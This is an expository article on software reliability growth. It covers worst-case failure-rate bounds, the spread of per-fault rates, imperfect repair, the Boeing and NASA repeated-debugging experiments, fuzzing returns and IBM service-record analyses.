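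The bound uses no failure data, so N must be estimated from other information, such as the size of the program and a typical defect density. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, note that the prediction is void if testers find more than N faults. They also assume that the input regions of different faults don't overlap, which allows the rates to be added.

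The bound applies to the expected failure rate, and a particular program can do worse. After 1,000 hours, the worst possible rate for a fault is 0.001 per hour, and a fault with that rate has a 37% chance of remaining. If it is the program's only fault, the program's failure rate is 0.001 per hour in 37% of cases and zero in the rest, and the bound is the weighted average. A program with many faults is usually closer to its bound, in proportion. With 100 such faults, typically 27 to 46 survive, so the failure rate is between 0.027 and 0.046 per hour.

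If the program must run for a further s hours without failing, the most damaging fault is one with a failure rate of ln(1 + s/t)/s. This is lower than 1/t because a smaller fault has more time to cause a failure. A program that started with one fault and has had t hours of use and repair has at least a 75% chance of running for another t hours without failure. If it started with five faults, the minimum is only 24%.

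### How the spread of per-fault rates changes the curve

A program can reach the bound only if all its faults have the same rate, and then only when t = 1/λᵢ. The effort factor, which is total test time divided by the MTTF achieved, describes the other cases. Because the MTTF is 1/λ, this factor equals λt. It rises when the MTTF grows more slowly than the test time. If it stays constant, a tenfold increase in MTTF takes ten times as much total test time.

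One fault contributes λᵢt × e^(−λᵢt) to the expected effort factor. While the fault is likely to be undiscovered, the contribution rises almost in proportion to time, because testing costs hours and gains very little. It peaks at 1/e, or 0.37, when t = 1/λᵢ and then dies away. The contributions of different faults add up, so the total depends on whether their peaks coincide. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out three cases, shown here for 100 faults:

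| Spread of per-fault rates | Course of the effort factor | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | Rises until t = 1/λᵢ, then drops quickly | 37 (N/e) |
| Exponential, with many small faults and few large ones | Rises until t is 1 divided by the mean rate, then falls roughly as 1/t | 25 (N/4) |
| Reciprocal, over five powers of ten | Stays level until testing has worked through the range | 8.7 (N/11.5) |

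In a reciprocal spread, each tenfold range of rates holds the same number of faults. For example, 20 faults might have rates between 0.1 and 1 per hour, and another 20 between 0.01 and 0.1. Once testers have removed the faults in one range, those in the next range down cause most of the remaining failures. The failure rate falls as 1/t throughout, as it does in the Musa-Okumoto model. In the worked example with λ₀ = 10 and θ = 0.025, the effort factor levels off at 1/θ, or 40.

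Miller's parameter α covers these cases. Once t is much larger than β, the effort factor changes as t^(−α), so it falls when α is positive, stays level when α is zero and rises when α is negative, as under Duane's law. If the number of faults is finite, the factor must eventually fall, but this may not happen while anyone still uses the program. A fault with a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour makes its largest contribution after 10⁸ hours, or about 11,000 years.

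Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, tightened the bound by assuming a particular spread. To reach a fault deep inside nested branches, a program has to take the right turn at every branch, so the fault's rate is a product of many fractions. Products of many independent factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of those natural logarithms, the bound becomes

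λ(t) ≤ N/(√(2π) σt)

The bell curve limits how many faults can peak at the same time. A band of rates spanning a factor of e holds at most about N/(√(2π)σ) faults, even at the curve's centre. Bishop and Bloomfield give 2 or 3 as typical values of σ for complex software, so the resulting limit on the failure rate is two to three times lower than N/(et). With σ = 3, the limit for 100 faults after 1,000 hours falls from 0.037 to 0.013 per hour.

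Knowing the spread helps only modestly, because the worst case and the reciprocal case over five powers of ten differ by a factor of 4.2. If the reciprocal range extends down to about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, reaching a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still takes about a million years of use.

### The argument that failure rates fall as 1/t

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, argue that the level effort factor is the normal case for large programs. They did the work in 1995 and 1996 and learned only later that Bishop and Bloomfield had published an overlapping result. They measure time in tests. Let N be the number of faults left after t tests and E the probability that the next test fails, with a failure counted twice if two faults cause it. If programmers correctly repair every fault that causes a failure, then

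dN/dt = −E

Now consider the quantity S = N + Et. Its rate of change is dN/dt + E + t dE/dt, and the first two terms cancel. That leaves t dE/dt, which is negative because the failure rate is falling. S therefore never rises above its starting value, which is the original number of faults, N₀. It follows that

E ≤ (N₀ − N)/t

The right-hand side is the number of faults found divided by the number of tests, which is the average failure rate so far. A rate that only falls can't be higher than its average to date. Brady and colleagues call S the entropy of the program because the formulas match those of thermodynamics if 1/t is treated as temperature.

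Brady and colleagues also claim that E is approximately k/t, for some constant k smaller than N₀, over a wide range of t. The product Et is zero before testing starts and again when testers have tried every possible input, with a maximum of k in between. They argue that it stays near this maximum as long as t is much larger than the number of faults and much smaller than the number of possible inputs. They write Et as k − g(t) and show that g can't grow like a power of t, because Et can't be negative. They ignore any part of g that shrinks quickly and treat any part that changes very slowly as constant.

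This last step needs more than a large program. Suppose that a program has 100 faults and each makes one test in 1,000 fail. Et is 37 after 1,000 tests but only 0.05 after 10,000, although both test counts are well inside the range where Et should be level. The result holds if the per-fault failure rates have a reciprocal distribution, which Brady and colleagues derive from the 1/t law instead of establishing independently. As empirical support, they cite E. N. Adams's analysis of IBM service records, where fault rates spanned several powers of ten. The result also depends on tests being drawn at random from an unchanging distribution. Machine-learning theorists use a sum of the same form, with rare kinds of input in place of faults.

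If the 1/t law holds, rarely used code contributes as much to the failure rate as code in constant use. Suppose a component runs once in every n tests. After t tests it has run t/n times, so its failure rate per run is kn/t. Since it runs in one test out of n, its contribution per test is k/t, whatever n is. Similarly, reusing well-tested components has a limited effect, because the failure rate soon comes mainly from the new code around them.

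The constant k depends on how much of the input space the testers cover. Brady and colleagues report from experience that a team quickly reaches diminishing returns, but another tester then takes over and soon finds several important bugs. The new tester uses inputs that the previous one neglected. They conclude that testers with different habits will find more faults working at the same time than one after another.

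### Diminishing returns in a command and control system

Littlewood and Strigini followed one program, part of a command and control system, through 130 failures in testing. After every tenth failure from the 40th onwards, they used a growth model to estimate the current MTTF. They don't give a unit of time, but the effort factor can be calculated without one.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated MTTF | Effort factor |
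|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 10,089 | 375.0 | 26.9 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490.4 | 41.9 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896.4 | 63.0 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time rose 11.7-fold but the MTTF only 3.6-fold. (Dividing the last pair of figures gives an effort factor of 70.5, slightly above the 70.1 that Littlewood and Strigini give.) The failure rates show both causes of diminishing returns. The ten repairs after the 40th failure lowered the rate by about 0.0008 per unit of time, and the ten after the 120th by about 0.00017, roughly a fifth as much. The later ten failures also took nearly five times as long to occur. An hour of testing after the 120th failure therefore lowered the rate by about one twenty-third as much as an hour after the 40th.

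The effort factor is between 52% and 55% of the number of failures in every row. Duane's law with b slightly above 1/2 gives the same pattern, because under that law λt equals b times the expected number of failures. Part of this regularity may come from the growth model that produced the MTTFs, but the lengthening waits are raw data.

Bishop and Bloomfield's bound gives a minimum number of original faults, N, for a given effort factor, λt. Since λt is at most N/e, N is at least e × λt, so an effort factor of 70.1 implies at least roughly 190 original faults. Testers had seen 130 failures by then, so at least about 60 faults remained if each repair removed one. The total could be as low as 190 only if all faults had equal rates. With an exponential spread of rates, the program would have needed at least 280 faults, and with a reciprocal spread over five powers of ten, about 800.

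Littlewood and Strigini caution that this result comes from one program and one growth model. In tests of engineering systems generally, the failure rate can stop falling altogether. Jones examined 14 failure logs, most from military handbooks, in the NASA study *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*. He tracked total failures divided by total time, an average that lags behind the current failure rate. This average fell in ten of the logs, typically dropping fast for about six failures and then staying constant. In those ten, its final value averaged 17% of the initial one. While a failure rate stays constant, the effort factor rises in direct proportion to test time.

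### Changing use and slow diagnosis

Bishop and Bloomfield also checked how far their bound depends on its assumptions. Suppose a program with 100 faults has four separate modes of use, with 25 faults in each, and runs for 250 hours in each mode in turn. When users switch to a new mode, the failure rate can jump because nobody has exercised that mode's 25 faults. After 250 hours in that mode, the bound is 25/(e × 250), or 0.037 failures per hour, the same as for 100 faults after 1,000 hours in a single mode. The bound therefore still applies over periods much longer than the cycle of use.

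Field data from a telephone switch, the Tropico-R, show such jumps. Bishop and Bloomfield took N to be 175, 50% more than the number of known faults. The MTTF was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum, but it dropped again after long use, apparently when customers installed new switches with different configurations. Bishop and Bloomfield already knew the number of faults found when they set N, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone could have estimated N beforehand.

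In a real-time system, programmers may have to see several failures from the same fault before they can find it. If each fault causes d failures on average before its repair, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound becomes Nd/(et), so slow diagnosis raises the bound by a factor of d however long the system runs. With d = 5, the bound for 100 faults after 1,000 hours rises from 0.037 to 0.18 failures per hour, and guaranteeing any given failure rate takes five times as long.

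### Repairs that introduce new faults

Perfect repair is the assumption that programmers break most obviously. Suppose that each fix introduces r new faults on average, and that fixes to the new faults do the same. The original N faults lead to Nr new ones, which lead to Nr² more, and so on. For r below 1, the total number of repairs is

N + Nr + Nr² + … = N/(1 − r)

The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a software measurement specialist, that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising to more than 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. At 7%, a program with 100 defects would need about 108 repairs, including repairs to the newly introduced defects. It would need 125 at 20% and 1,000 at 90%, and at 100% the repairs would never end.

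How the failure rate responds depends on the sizes of the new faults. If every fault, old or new, has the same rate φ, the expected number of faults falls by (1 − r)φ per fault per hour, so

λ(t) = Nφe^(−(1−r)φt)

Any given reduction in the failure rate takes 1/(1 − r) times as much testing as it would with perfect repair. That is 25% more at r = 0.2 and twice as much at r = 0.5. At r = 1 the failure rate doesn't improve. But if each new fault is half the size of the one it replaces, the program keeps getting more reliable even at r = 1, although it never runs out of faults.

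Brady and colleagues mention that their starting equation could be replaced with dN/dt = −0.85E, in which each failure leads to the net removal of only 0.85 faults. Here r = 0.15, and the 1/t argument still holds. They think perfect repair is often a good approximation, because many professional developers rerun automated tests after each change and so catch new faults that affect inputs they have already tested.

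Bishop and Bloomfield give a different reason why occasional bad fixes matter less over long use. If a repair at time c introduces a new fault, that fault has been exposed to use for only t − c hours, and the most it can contribute is

1/(e(t − c))

If the bad fix comes at 1,000 hours, the new fault could contribute up to 0.0037 failures per hour at 1,100 hours, eleven times the limit for a fault present from the start. By 10,000 hours, its limit is only 11% higher than the older fault's. If each bad fix only replaces one fault with another, the bound for the original N faults is nearly correct again by then. Tests of the reactor programs that Bishop had studied showed this pattern. One failure came much earlier than the bound would suggest because a correction had introduced a fault, but this made little difference to later reliability growth.

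This reasoning depends on the last bad fix being long ago. One hour after a repair, a new fault can contribute at most 0.37 per hour to the failure rate, and bringing that one fault's limit down to 10⁻⁹ takes another 3.7 × 10⁸ hours. Littlewood and Strigini therefore reject the assumption of perfect repair for safety-critical software. To be confident that a program is even as reliable as it was before its last failure, an engineer must be confident that the fix introduced no new fault. They see no way to gain that confidence except to run the program for a long time without a failure from the fix. In 1993 they found that researchers had hardly studied fixes that introduce new faults. *Software Reliability Growth Model Considering Imperfect Debugging and Fault Removal Efficiency* (Samal, 2025) proposes a growth model that allows for new faults and for changes in the testing team's efficiency.

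Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, put a number on the risk for systems that act on demand. Suppose that the old version is known to fail with probability p per demand, and that an assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse. With nothing else to go on, the worst case is that a good replacement is exactly as reliable as the old version and a bad one fails every time. The expected probability of failure is then

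cp + (1 − c) = 1 − (1 − p)c

For p = 10⁻⁴ and 99% confidence, this is about 0.01, or 100 times the failure probability of the old version. Almost all of that 0.01 comes from the 1% chance that the new version is worse. Even an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can claim only the old figure of 10⁻⁴, with no credit for the repair.

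## Controlled experiments that measured the failure rate of single faults

Researchers can measure the failure rate of each fault in a program by debugging the same original code many times, with new random inputs each time. NASA paid for experiments of this kind at Boeing, and Nagel and Skrivan (1982) reported the first results in *Software reliability*.

### Debugging the same program fifty times

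*Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) describes the method in a follow-up study. Two Boeing programmers, A and B, each wrote programs for three problems. A1 is programmer A's solution to problem 1, a missile-tracking simulation. Each problem already had a program that had been in use for some time.

A new program first had to compile and pass a few fixed test cases. The experimenters then ran it and the older program on the same random inputs, drawn from a specified distribution. If the outputs differed, or the operating system reported an error, they identified the fault, recorded the number of inputs since the last failure, and repaired it. The run ended when they found a fault that would take too much work to fix or reached a limit on the number of inputs. They then restored the original code and started again with new random inputs. They did this 50 times for each program.

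Runs of the same program could differ a lot. In one run of program A3, fault 1 caused a failure on the second input, fault 7 after six more and fault 9 after another 12. In another, faults 1, 7, 2, 6 and 10 appeared in that order, after waits of 10, 54, 10, 242 and 331 inputs.

The estimate of a per-fault rate is then

rate per input = (runs in which the fault caused a failure) / (inputs that the fault was exposed to, over all runs)

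Exposure ends when the fault causes a failure or the run stops. One fault in A1 caused failures in 30 of the 50 runs, over a total exposure of about 24,600 inputs, so its failure rate was 0.0012 per input.

### Program A1

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reproduce the 1982 failure rates for A1. Nagel and colleagues later found errors in that data and recalculated the rates. Butler and Finelli number the stages from one, but the 1984 tables show that the rate of 0.98 applies before any repair.

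| Repairs so far | Failures per input, 1982 | Failures per input, recalculated | Share of the original rate removed by the latest repair (1982 figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.00077 | 0.00061 | 0.04% |

The first two repairs removed 99.7% of the failure rate. The second repair took about nine inputs to reach and lowered the rate by 0.1 failures per input, while the fifth took about 850 inputs and lowered it by 0.0004. Over the 50 runs, the experimenters saw ten different faults in A1, with failure rates from 0.82 to 0.000017 per input, a ratio of nearly 50,000 to 1. The lowest rates are uncertain because the two rarest faults each appeared in only one run.

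Nagel and Skrivan found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of repairs. For A1, Butler and Finelli's fitted line has a slope of −1.415, so on average each repair divides the failure rate by 4.1. Some measured rates are far from the line, though. At the third stage the line gives 0.018 failures per input, seven times the measured rate, and at the sixth it gives 0.00026, a third of the measured rate. The first repair divided the rate by 9 and the second by 41, while the last three divided it by only about 1.5 each.

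These gaps affect forecasts. Nagel and colleagues fitted such lines to the early stages of several programs and used them to predict the failure rate at the next stage. Only 53% of the predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured rate. For A1 after four particular repairs, the predicted rate was 0.00011 failures per input and the measured rate was 0.00091. For another program, E1, the predicted rate was 0.022, about 30 times too high.

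### Which growth models the results contradict

The spread of per-fault rates contradicts the Jelinski-Moranda, Goel-Okumoto and Musa basic models, which assume that all faults have the same failure rate. Repairing five of A1's ten known faults cut its failure rate to less than a thousandth of what it had been, whereas equal faults would have meant a cut of only half. Nagel and Skrivan concluded that the spread invalidated many growth models popular at the time.

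Moranda's geometric model and the Musa-Okumoto model both assume that each repair removes a fixed fraction of the remaining failure rate, so the rate falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The geometric model also assumes that the waits between failures are independent, but they were not. In one program, D3, the correlation between the total time to the sixth failure and the wait for the seventh was 0.59. Miller's theory predicts such correlations when faults have unequal failure rates.

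The waits were close to exponential. Nagel and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the share of runs that had not yet reached their next failure, which should give a straight line if the waits are exponential. The points followed a line, except that very long waits were rarer than it implied. Their plotting rule may be partly responsible, since it bends the end of the plot in this direction even for exponential data. With 50 waits, the rule places the second-longest at a height of 3.9, although its expected length is only 3.5 times the mean.

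### New programmers, languages and inputs

Replication is very rare in software engineering, according to Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis*, a blog post recommending the 1982 report, but this experiment has been replicated several times. For the 1984 study, three more programmers, C, D and E, wrote six new programs, and the experimenters again ran each 50 times. The table includes four of the new programs and, for comparison, the two earlier programs for problem 1.

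| Program | Programmer and language | Faults seen | Initial failures per input | Largest per-fault rate | Smallest per-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Junior, FORTRAN | 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| B1 | About five years' experience, FORTRAN | 7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D1 | Over 20 years' experience, FORTRAN | 4 | 0.0013 | 0.00094 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| E1 | Senior, FORTRAN | 7 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
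| C3 | Highly experienced, assembler | 13 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D3 | Over 20 years' experience, assembler | 15 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The other two new programs, D4 and E4, had one fault each. After those faults were repaired, D4 ran for 25,000 inputs and E4 for 22,000 without another failure. Nagel and colleagues concluded that the problem was too easy. They also advised caution about C3 because its programmer was under personal stress at the time.

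Programmer D's FORTRAN program started with a far lower failure rate than the other three programs for the same problem, but each repair then reduced its rate by a similar factor. Nagel and colleagues tentatively suggest that experience lowers the initial failure rate and hardly affects the slope. Apart from two problems that seemed too simple, the slopes in both studies lay between 0.5 and 1.5, so each repair typically divided the failure rate by 1.6 to 4.5. Each programmer wrote only one program per problem, so nobody can separate the effect of experience from luck.

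D3 gives the most detailed data on how failure rates differ between faults. The rates of its 15 faults span six powers of ten, with 2, 1, 2, 4, 2 and 4 faults in successive tenfold ranges from highest to lowest. This is roughly the reciprocal distribution for which Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation gives a constant effort factor. The run totals are consistent with that result. Between the third and seventh repairs, the average number of inputs tested rose from 29 to 1,535, and the MTTF rose from 41 inputs to about 3,060. The effort factor stayed between 0.36 and 0.70 throughout, with no upward trend, whereas it more than tripled in the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini followed.

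The experimenters also reran A3 and B3 with a different distribution of inputs. Both programs do calculations for earth satellites and take three points on the globe as input. The points were spread evenly over the sphere in the first study and clustered towards the equator in the second. The failure rate of one fault in B3 fell from 0.081 to 0.013 per input. A fault in A3 that had a rate of 0.010 in the first study never appeared in the second, while another became more than five times as frequent. The logarithm of the whole program's failure rate still fell roughly linearly.

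### The radar-tracking experiments

The Research Triangle Institute repeated the experiment for NASA with a version of problem 1. Dunham and Pierce (1986), in *An experiment in software reliability*, again found that faults had significantly different failure rates and that the program's failure rate fell approximately log-linearly as faults were removed. They ran the repeated debugging by hand. Dunham and Lauterbach (1988), in *An Experiment in Software Reliability*, automated it and debugged each of three programs 100 times, with up to 10,000 inputs per run.

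Dunham and Lauterbach studied three programs, one of which had a single fault. For the other two, they tested whether all faults had the same failure rate. If so, the test statistic would be around 11 for one program and 16 for the other, but it was about 7,000 and 7,800. The third program's failure rate fell from 0.81 per input to 0.000027 after seven corrections, an average factor of 4.4 per correction, although the final rate is based on only five failures. Some of that program's faults always caused failures on the same inputs, so one correction could remove several of them.

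Programmers had made 20 fixes to the third program, but replaying the failures showed that three of the fixes addressed faults that did not exist. In an ordinary project, these three would have counted as successful repairs.

Dunham and Lauterbach also found faults that affected each other. They built versions of one program with only fault 7, only fault 8, and both, and ran all three on the same 1.72 million inputs:

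| Faults present | Inputs that caused a failure |
|---|---|
| Only fault 7 | 1,607 |
| Only fault 8 | 1,502 |
| Both | 5,021 |

Almost all the failures of the version with both faults (4,990) were on inputs that each single-fault version handled correctly. Repairing either fault would prevent the failures on those inputs, so a programmer would probably fix whichever turned up first and never notice the other. If failure rates added up, the version with both faults would fail on at most 3,109 inputs.

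The two faults could also cancel out. Correctly removing fault 8 would reduce the number of failing inputs from 5,021 to 1,607, but the program had given the right answer on 1,595 of those 1,607 before the fix. The fix contains no mistake, yet it breaks the assumption of perfect repair because it causes new failures. In another pair of faults, a correct repair could expose more failures than it removed and so raise the failure rate. Dunham and Lauterbach had too little data to judge how common such pairs are.

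### Small programs and random inputs

Nagel and colleagues chose control over realism. They argue that so many things vary at once in real projects that it is hard to tell from the data what affects reliability. Their experiments isolate the effect of the faults themselves, and are strong evidence that the failure rates of faults made by one programmer in one short program can differ by a factor of thousands.

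These experiments are much weaker evidence about mature software. A program that fails on 98% of its inputs has barely been tested, and most projects would remove such faults before they started keeping a failure log. The rarest fault measured, in D1, caused about 3.4 failures per million inputs. Butler and Finelli give ten inputs per second as a typical rate for a digital flight control system. At that rate, this fault would cause a failure about every eight hours. Such an experiment could not come close to measuring faults that cause failures at rates near 10⁻⁹ per hour, even if the straight line continues that far.

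More carefully written programs can contain too few faults to study. Dunham and Pierce (1986) also tested a flight control law for an aircraft's pitch axis and found only four faults in one implementation, not enough for a planned analysis of failures in bursts.

The design excludes other sources of failure too. The specification was fixed and each program had one author, which ruled out misunderstandings between teams. Comparing a program with an older one misses any mistake they share. The inputs were independent, unlike the drifting sensor readings that Bishop imitated. IBM's service records, which come from software with many users, fill some of these gaps.

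### Fuzzing and the cost of the next bug

Fuzzing tests much larger programs by running them on a huge number of generated inputs and checking for crashes and similar errors. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they keep any input that reaches new code and alter it to make further inputs.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. They found that discovering the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, while finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more. If each further bug requires twice as many machines, ten further bugs require 1,024 times as many. In their tests for known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating the number of additional bugs to the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation.

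They simulated the larger fleets instead of running them. To represent twice as many machines, they halved every recorded time, which assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead. The result therefore shows the effect of more testing time, not of more machines. The number of bugs found grows as the logarithm of the number of inputs tried, much as failures grow with time in the Musa-Okumoto growth model.

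The vulnerability data came from 25 programs, and LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so the curve describes how much the difficulty of finding a first bug varies between programs. It doesn't cover later bugs in the same program. For single programs, the evidence is about new code reached instead of bugs found. The straight line fitted the new-code data well for LibFuzzer but less consistently for AFL, where it explained between 73% and 98% of the variation in one measure of coverage across six programs.

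*UltraFuzz* (2020) reports experiments in which well-coordinated parallel fuzzers sped up by a factor greater than the number of machines, even after coordination overhead. Additional machines are therefore more useful than Böhme and Falk assumed when they converted machines to time, but this doesn't change how discoveries slow down within a single campaign.

*Raise or Check?* (2026) compares ways of allocating fuzzing sessions in a simulation. A strategy that often assigned extra sessions had the highest rate of triggering vulnerabilities, 2.78%, and needed 680 sessions per vulnerability found. Another reached 2.32% with 180 sessions per vulnerability, and the fewest any strategy needed was 92.

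In a project that is still being developed, newly written faults can sustain a steady flow of discoveries even while older faults become harder to find. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. Detection rates were high at first because many bugs were already there when fuzzing began. Coverage kept growing as sessions accumulated, and bugs were more likely to be found when coverage had risen or fallen. They also cite a 2021 study by Zhu and others, who traced 77% of fuzzing bugs to recent code changes.

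## Service records: how unequal the faults in large systems are

The laboratory experiments could not measure faults much rarer than a few failures per million inputs, but researchers can study rarer faults using service records, which combine the experience of many users. If 5,000 customers each run a program for a year, a fault that would affect any one of them once in 5,000 years on average has a 63% chance of causing a failure for at least one of them that year.

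### Adams's study of nine IBM products

Edward Adams analysed records of this kind in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, published in an IBM journal in 1984. The records covered design errors that IBM's customers reported from 1975 to 1980, according to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005). *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints the results for nine of IBM's most widely used products, including the MVS operating system, the Cobol programming language and the IMS database system.

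Adams treated failures as random events in execution time and assumed that each fault causes failures at its own characteristic rate. The MTTFs in his table are therefore classes in a statistical model, each about 3.2 times as long as the next. The first three columns below give his averages for the nine products, and the last column applies those averages to a program with 1,000 faults.

| MTTF of one fault, in years of use | Share of faults | Share of failures | Failures per year from 1,000 faults |
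|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% | 0.07 |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.18 |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 0.37 |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% | 1.04 |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% | 1.58 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% | 2.00 |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% | 2.53 |

The share of failures follows from the first two columns. The rarest class has 334 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, so together they produce 334/5,000, or 0.07, failures per year. That is 0.8% of the 8.44 failures per year that all 1,000 faults produce.

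The share of faults is easy to confuse with the share of failures. Cobb and Mills label the share of faults "percent failures", although their calculations treat it as a share of fixes. Ladkin notes that a third of the reports concerned faults too rare for testing to find, and concludes that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures. But in Adams's table, that third of the faults causes less than 1% of failures.

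The proportions of faults in each class are similar in all nine products, with 31% to 34% in the rarest class. The concentration of failures varies much more, because it depends on a few common faults. The two most common classes contain 2.5% of the faults and cause 69% of the failures in one product, but contain 0.5% of the faults and cause 21% of the failures in another.

### What a repair gains one user

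A customer who runs the program with 1,000 faults continuously has a failure every 43 days on average. If IBM repairs the 14 faults in the two classes that cause failures most often, the failure rate drops by 54%, from 8.44 to 3.91 per year, and the MTTF rises to 93 days. If it instead repairs the 334 faults that cause failures least often, it prevents one failure every 15 years, and the MTTF rises by about eight hours.

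Cobb and Mills use these figures to argue for testing with realistic inputs, which tends to find common faults first. They assume that tests designed to cover every path through the code are as likely to find a rare fault as a common one. They calculate that the next repair raises the MTTF 21 times as much with realistic inputs as with path coverage. Using the averages in the table, the expected fall in the failure rate is about 30 times as large. Both figures depend on their assumption about path coverage, which Adams's data do not test.

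### When to install a fix

In preventive service, customers install fixes for faults that have not yet affected them. Adams concluded that most of the benefit comes from fixing a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which customers find early in a product's life. He thought that once the product has had hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would do better to install most further fixes only after encountering the problems they correct.

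The table shows why the date of discovery matters. Suppose a program starts with faults in these proportions and its customers accumulate a combined 300 months (25 years) of use. By then, a fault with an MTTF of 1.58 years has almost certainly appeared, while one with an MTTF of 50 years has a 61% chance of still being hidden. About 84% of the faults discovered at that stage have MTTFs of 50 years or more. A customer who plans to use the program for another ten years has at most an 18% chance of encountering any given one of these, and only a 0.2% chance if it is in the rarest class.

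Installing a fix takes work and can introduce a new fault. If 7% of fixes do so, as Capers Jones estimated, and the new faults have the average rate in Adams's table (one failure in 118 years), each fix adds an average of one failure in about 1,700 years. Fixing a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years then makes the program slightly less reliable, and fixing a 1,580-year fault roughly breaks even. Fixing a 50-year fault still clearly improves reliability, so the case for leaving such faults alone depends on the work of preparing, distributing and installing fixes.

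Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to faults introduced by earlier fixes, but in his own summary Adams claims only that fixes can cause additional problems.

### Siemens network software and the Linux kernel

Wagner and Fischer, in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, report a simpler pattern from several older projects in Siemens's communication networks department. If engineers rank the faults from most to least frequent, each has a rate that is a fixed fraction, d, of the one before:

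pₙ = p₁dⁿ⁻¹

Here pₙ is the probability that the n-th fault causes a failure during one "incident", a task that a user performs. In past Siemens projects, d was between 0.92 and 0.96. The rates add up to p₁/(1 − d), so repairing the most frequent fault removes a fraction 1 − d of the failure rate, or 4% to 8%. In the small programs that Nagel and colleagues studied, a typical repair removed 38% to 78% of the failure rate. Large systems evidently have many more faults with similar failure rates, so no single repair helps as much.

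A geometric sequence is another case of the reciprocal spread. With the Siemens values of d, each tenfold range of rates holds the same number of faults, between 28 and 56 depending on d, and the effort factor levels off at about 12 to 24. Wagner and Fischer assume that the sequence never ends, partly because fixes and updates keep adding faults, but nobody can confirm from a failure log that it continues among the rarest faults.

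Adams's products do not fit a geometric sequence. For every 1,000 faults, successive tenfold ranges of rates contain 14, 77, 293 and 616, with the most frequent first. If a program starts with these faults and programmers repair each perfectly after its first failure, the effort factor keeps rising for a long time:

| Combined use by all customers | MTTF for one customer | Effort factor |
|---|---|---|
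| 5 years | 87 days | 21 |
| 50 years | 8 months | 76 |
| 500 years | 2.8 years | 178 |

A hundred times as much use increases the program's mean time to failure only about 12 times, because each time testers finish with one group of faults, the next group is larger.

Recent studies count fixes per source file more often than they measure per-fault rates. Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026) revisits one such dataset, from 100 GitHub projects, to see whether heavily used code accounts for most of the fixes. The dataset cannot settle this because it lacks the files' ages, and older files have had more time to accumulate fixes.

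The Linux kernel has better records, because its developers log which earlier change introduced each fault they fix. Shape of Code used a dataset of 90,760 such fixes and fitted curves for 53 releases. On average, 58% of the fixes made after a release came more than 200 days after it. From that point, the total number of fixes grew roughly as the cube root of time, so it doubled when the time increased about eightfold. This is slower than the square-root growth in Duane's law with b = 1/2, but the comparison is loose because calendar days do not measure use. The number of users grows as Linux distributions adopt a release, and later development deletes some faulty code before anyone reports a failure from it.

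### What problem reports miss

A fault enters the service record only after someone encounters and reports it. Suppose a program has 100 faults, each with an MTTF of 5,000 years, and its customers have accumulated 1,000 years of use. About 18 of the faults will have caused a failure, nearly all of them just once. One failure in 1,000 years suggests an MTTF of 1,000 years, so an analyst who estimated each rate separately would overestimate the rates of these 18 faults by a factor of five and miss the other 82. Adams's approach of estimating a distribution of rates can correct for this, but only if the distribution has the right shape for the rarest faults.

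A rate estimated from a single report is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from one-fortieth of the estimate to 5.6 times it. With ten reports, the interval narrows to between half the estimate and 1.8 times it. Adams's figures for his most common classes are therefore probably much more reliable than those for his rarest, provided that customers reported repeated failures and IBM counted them.

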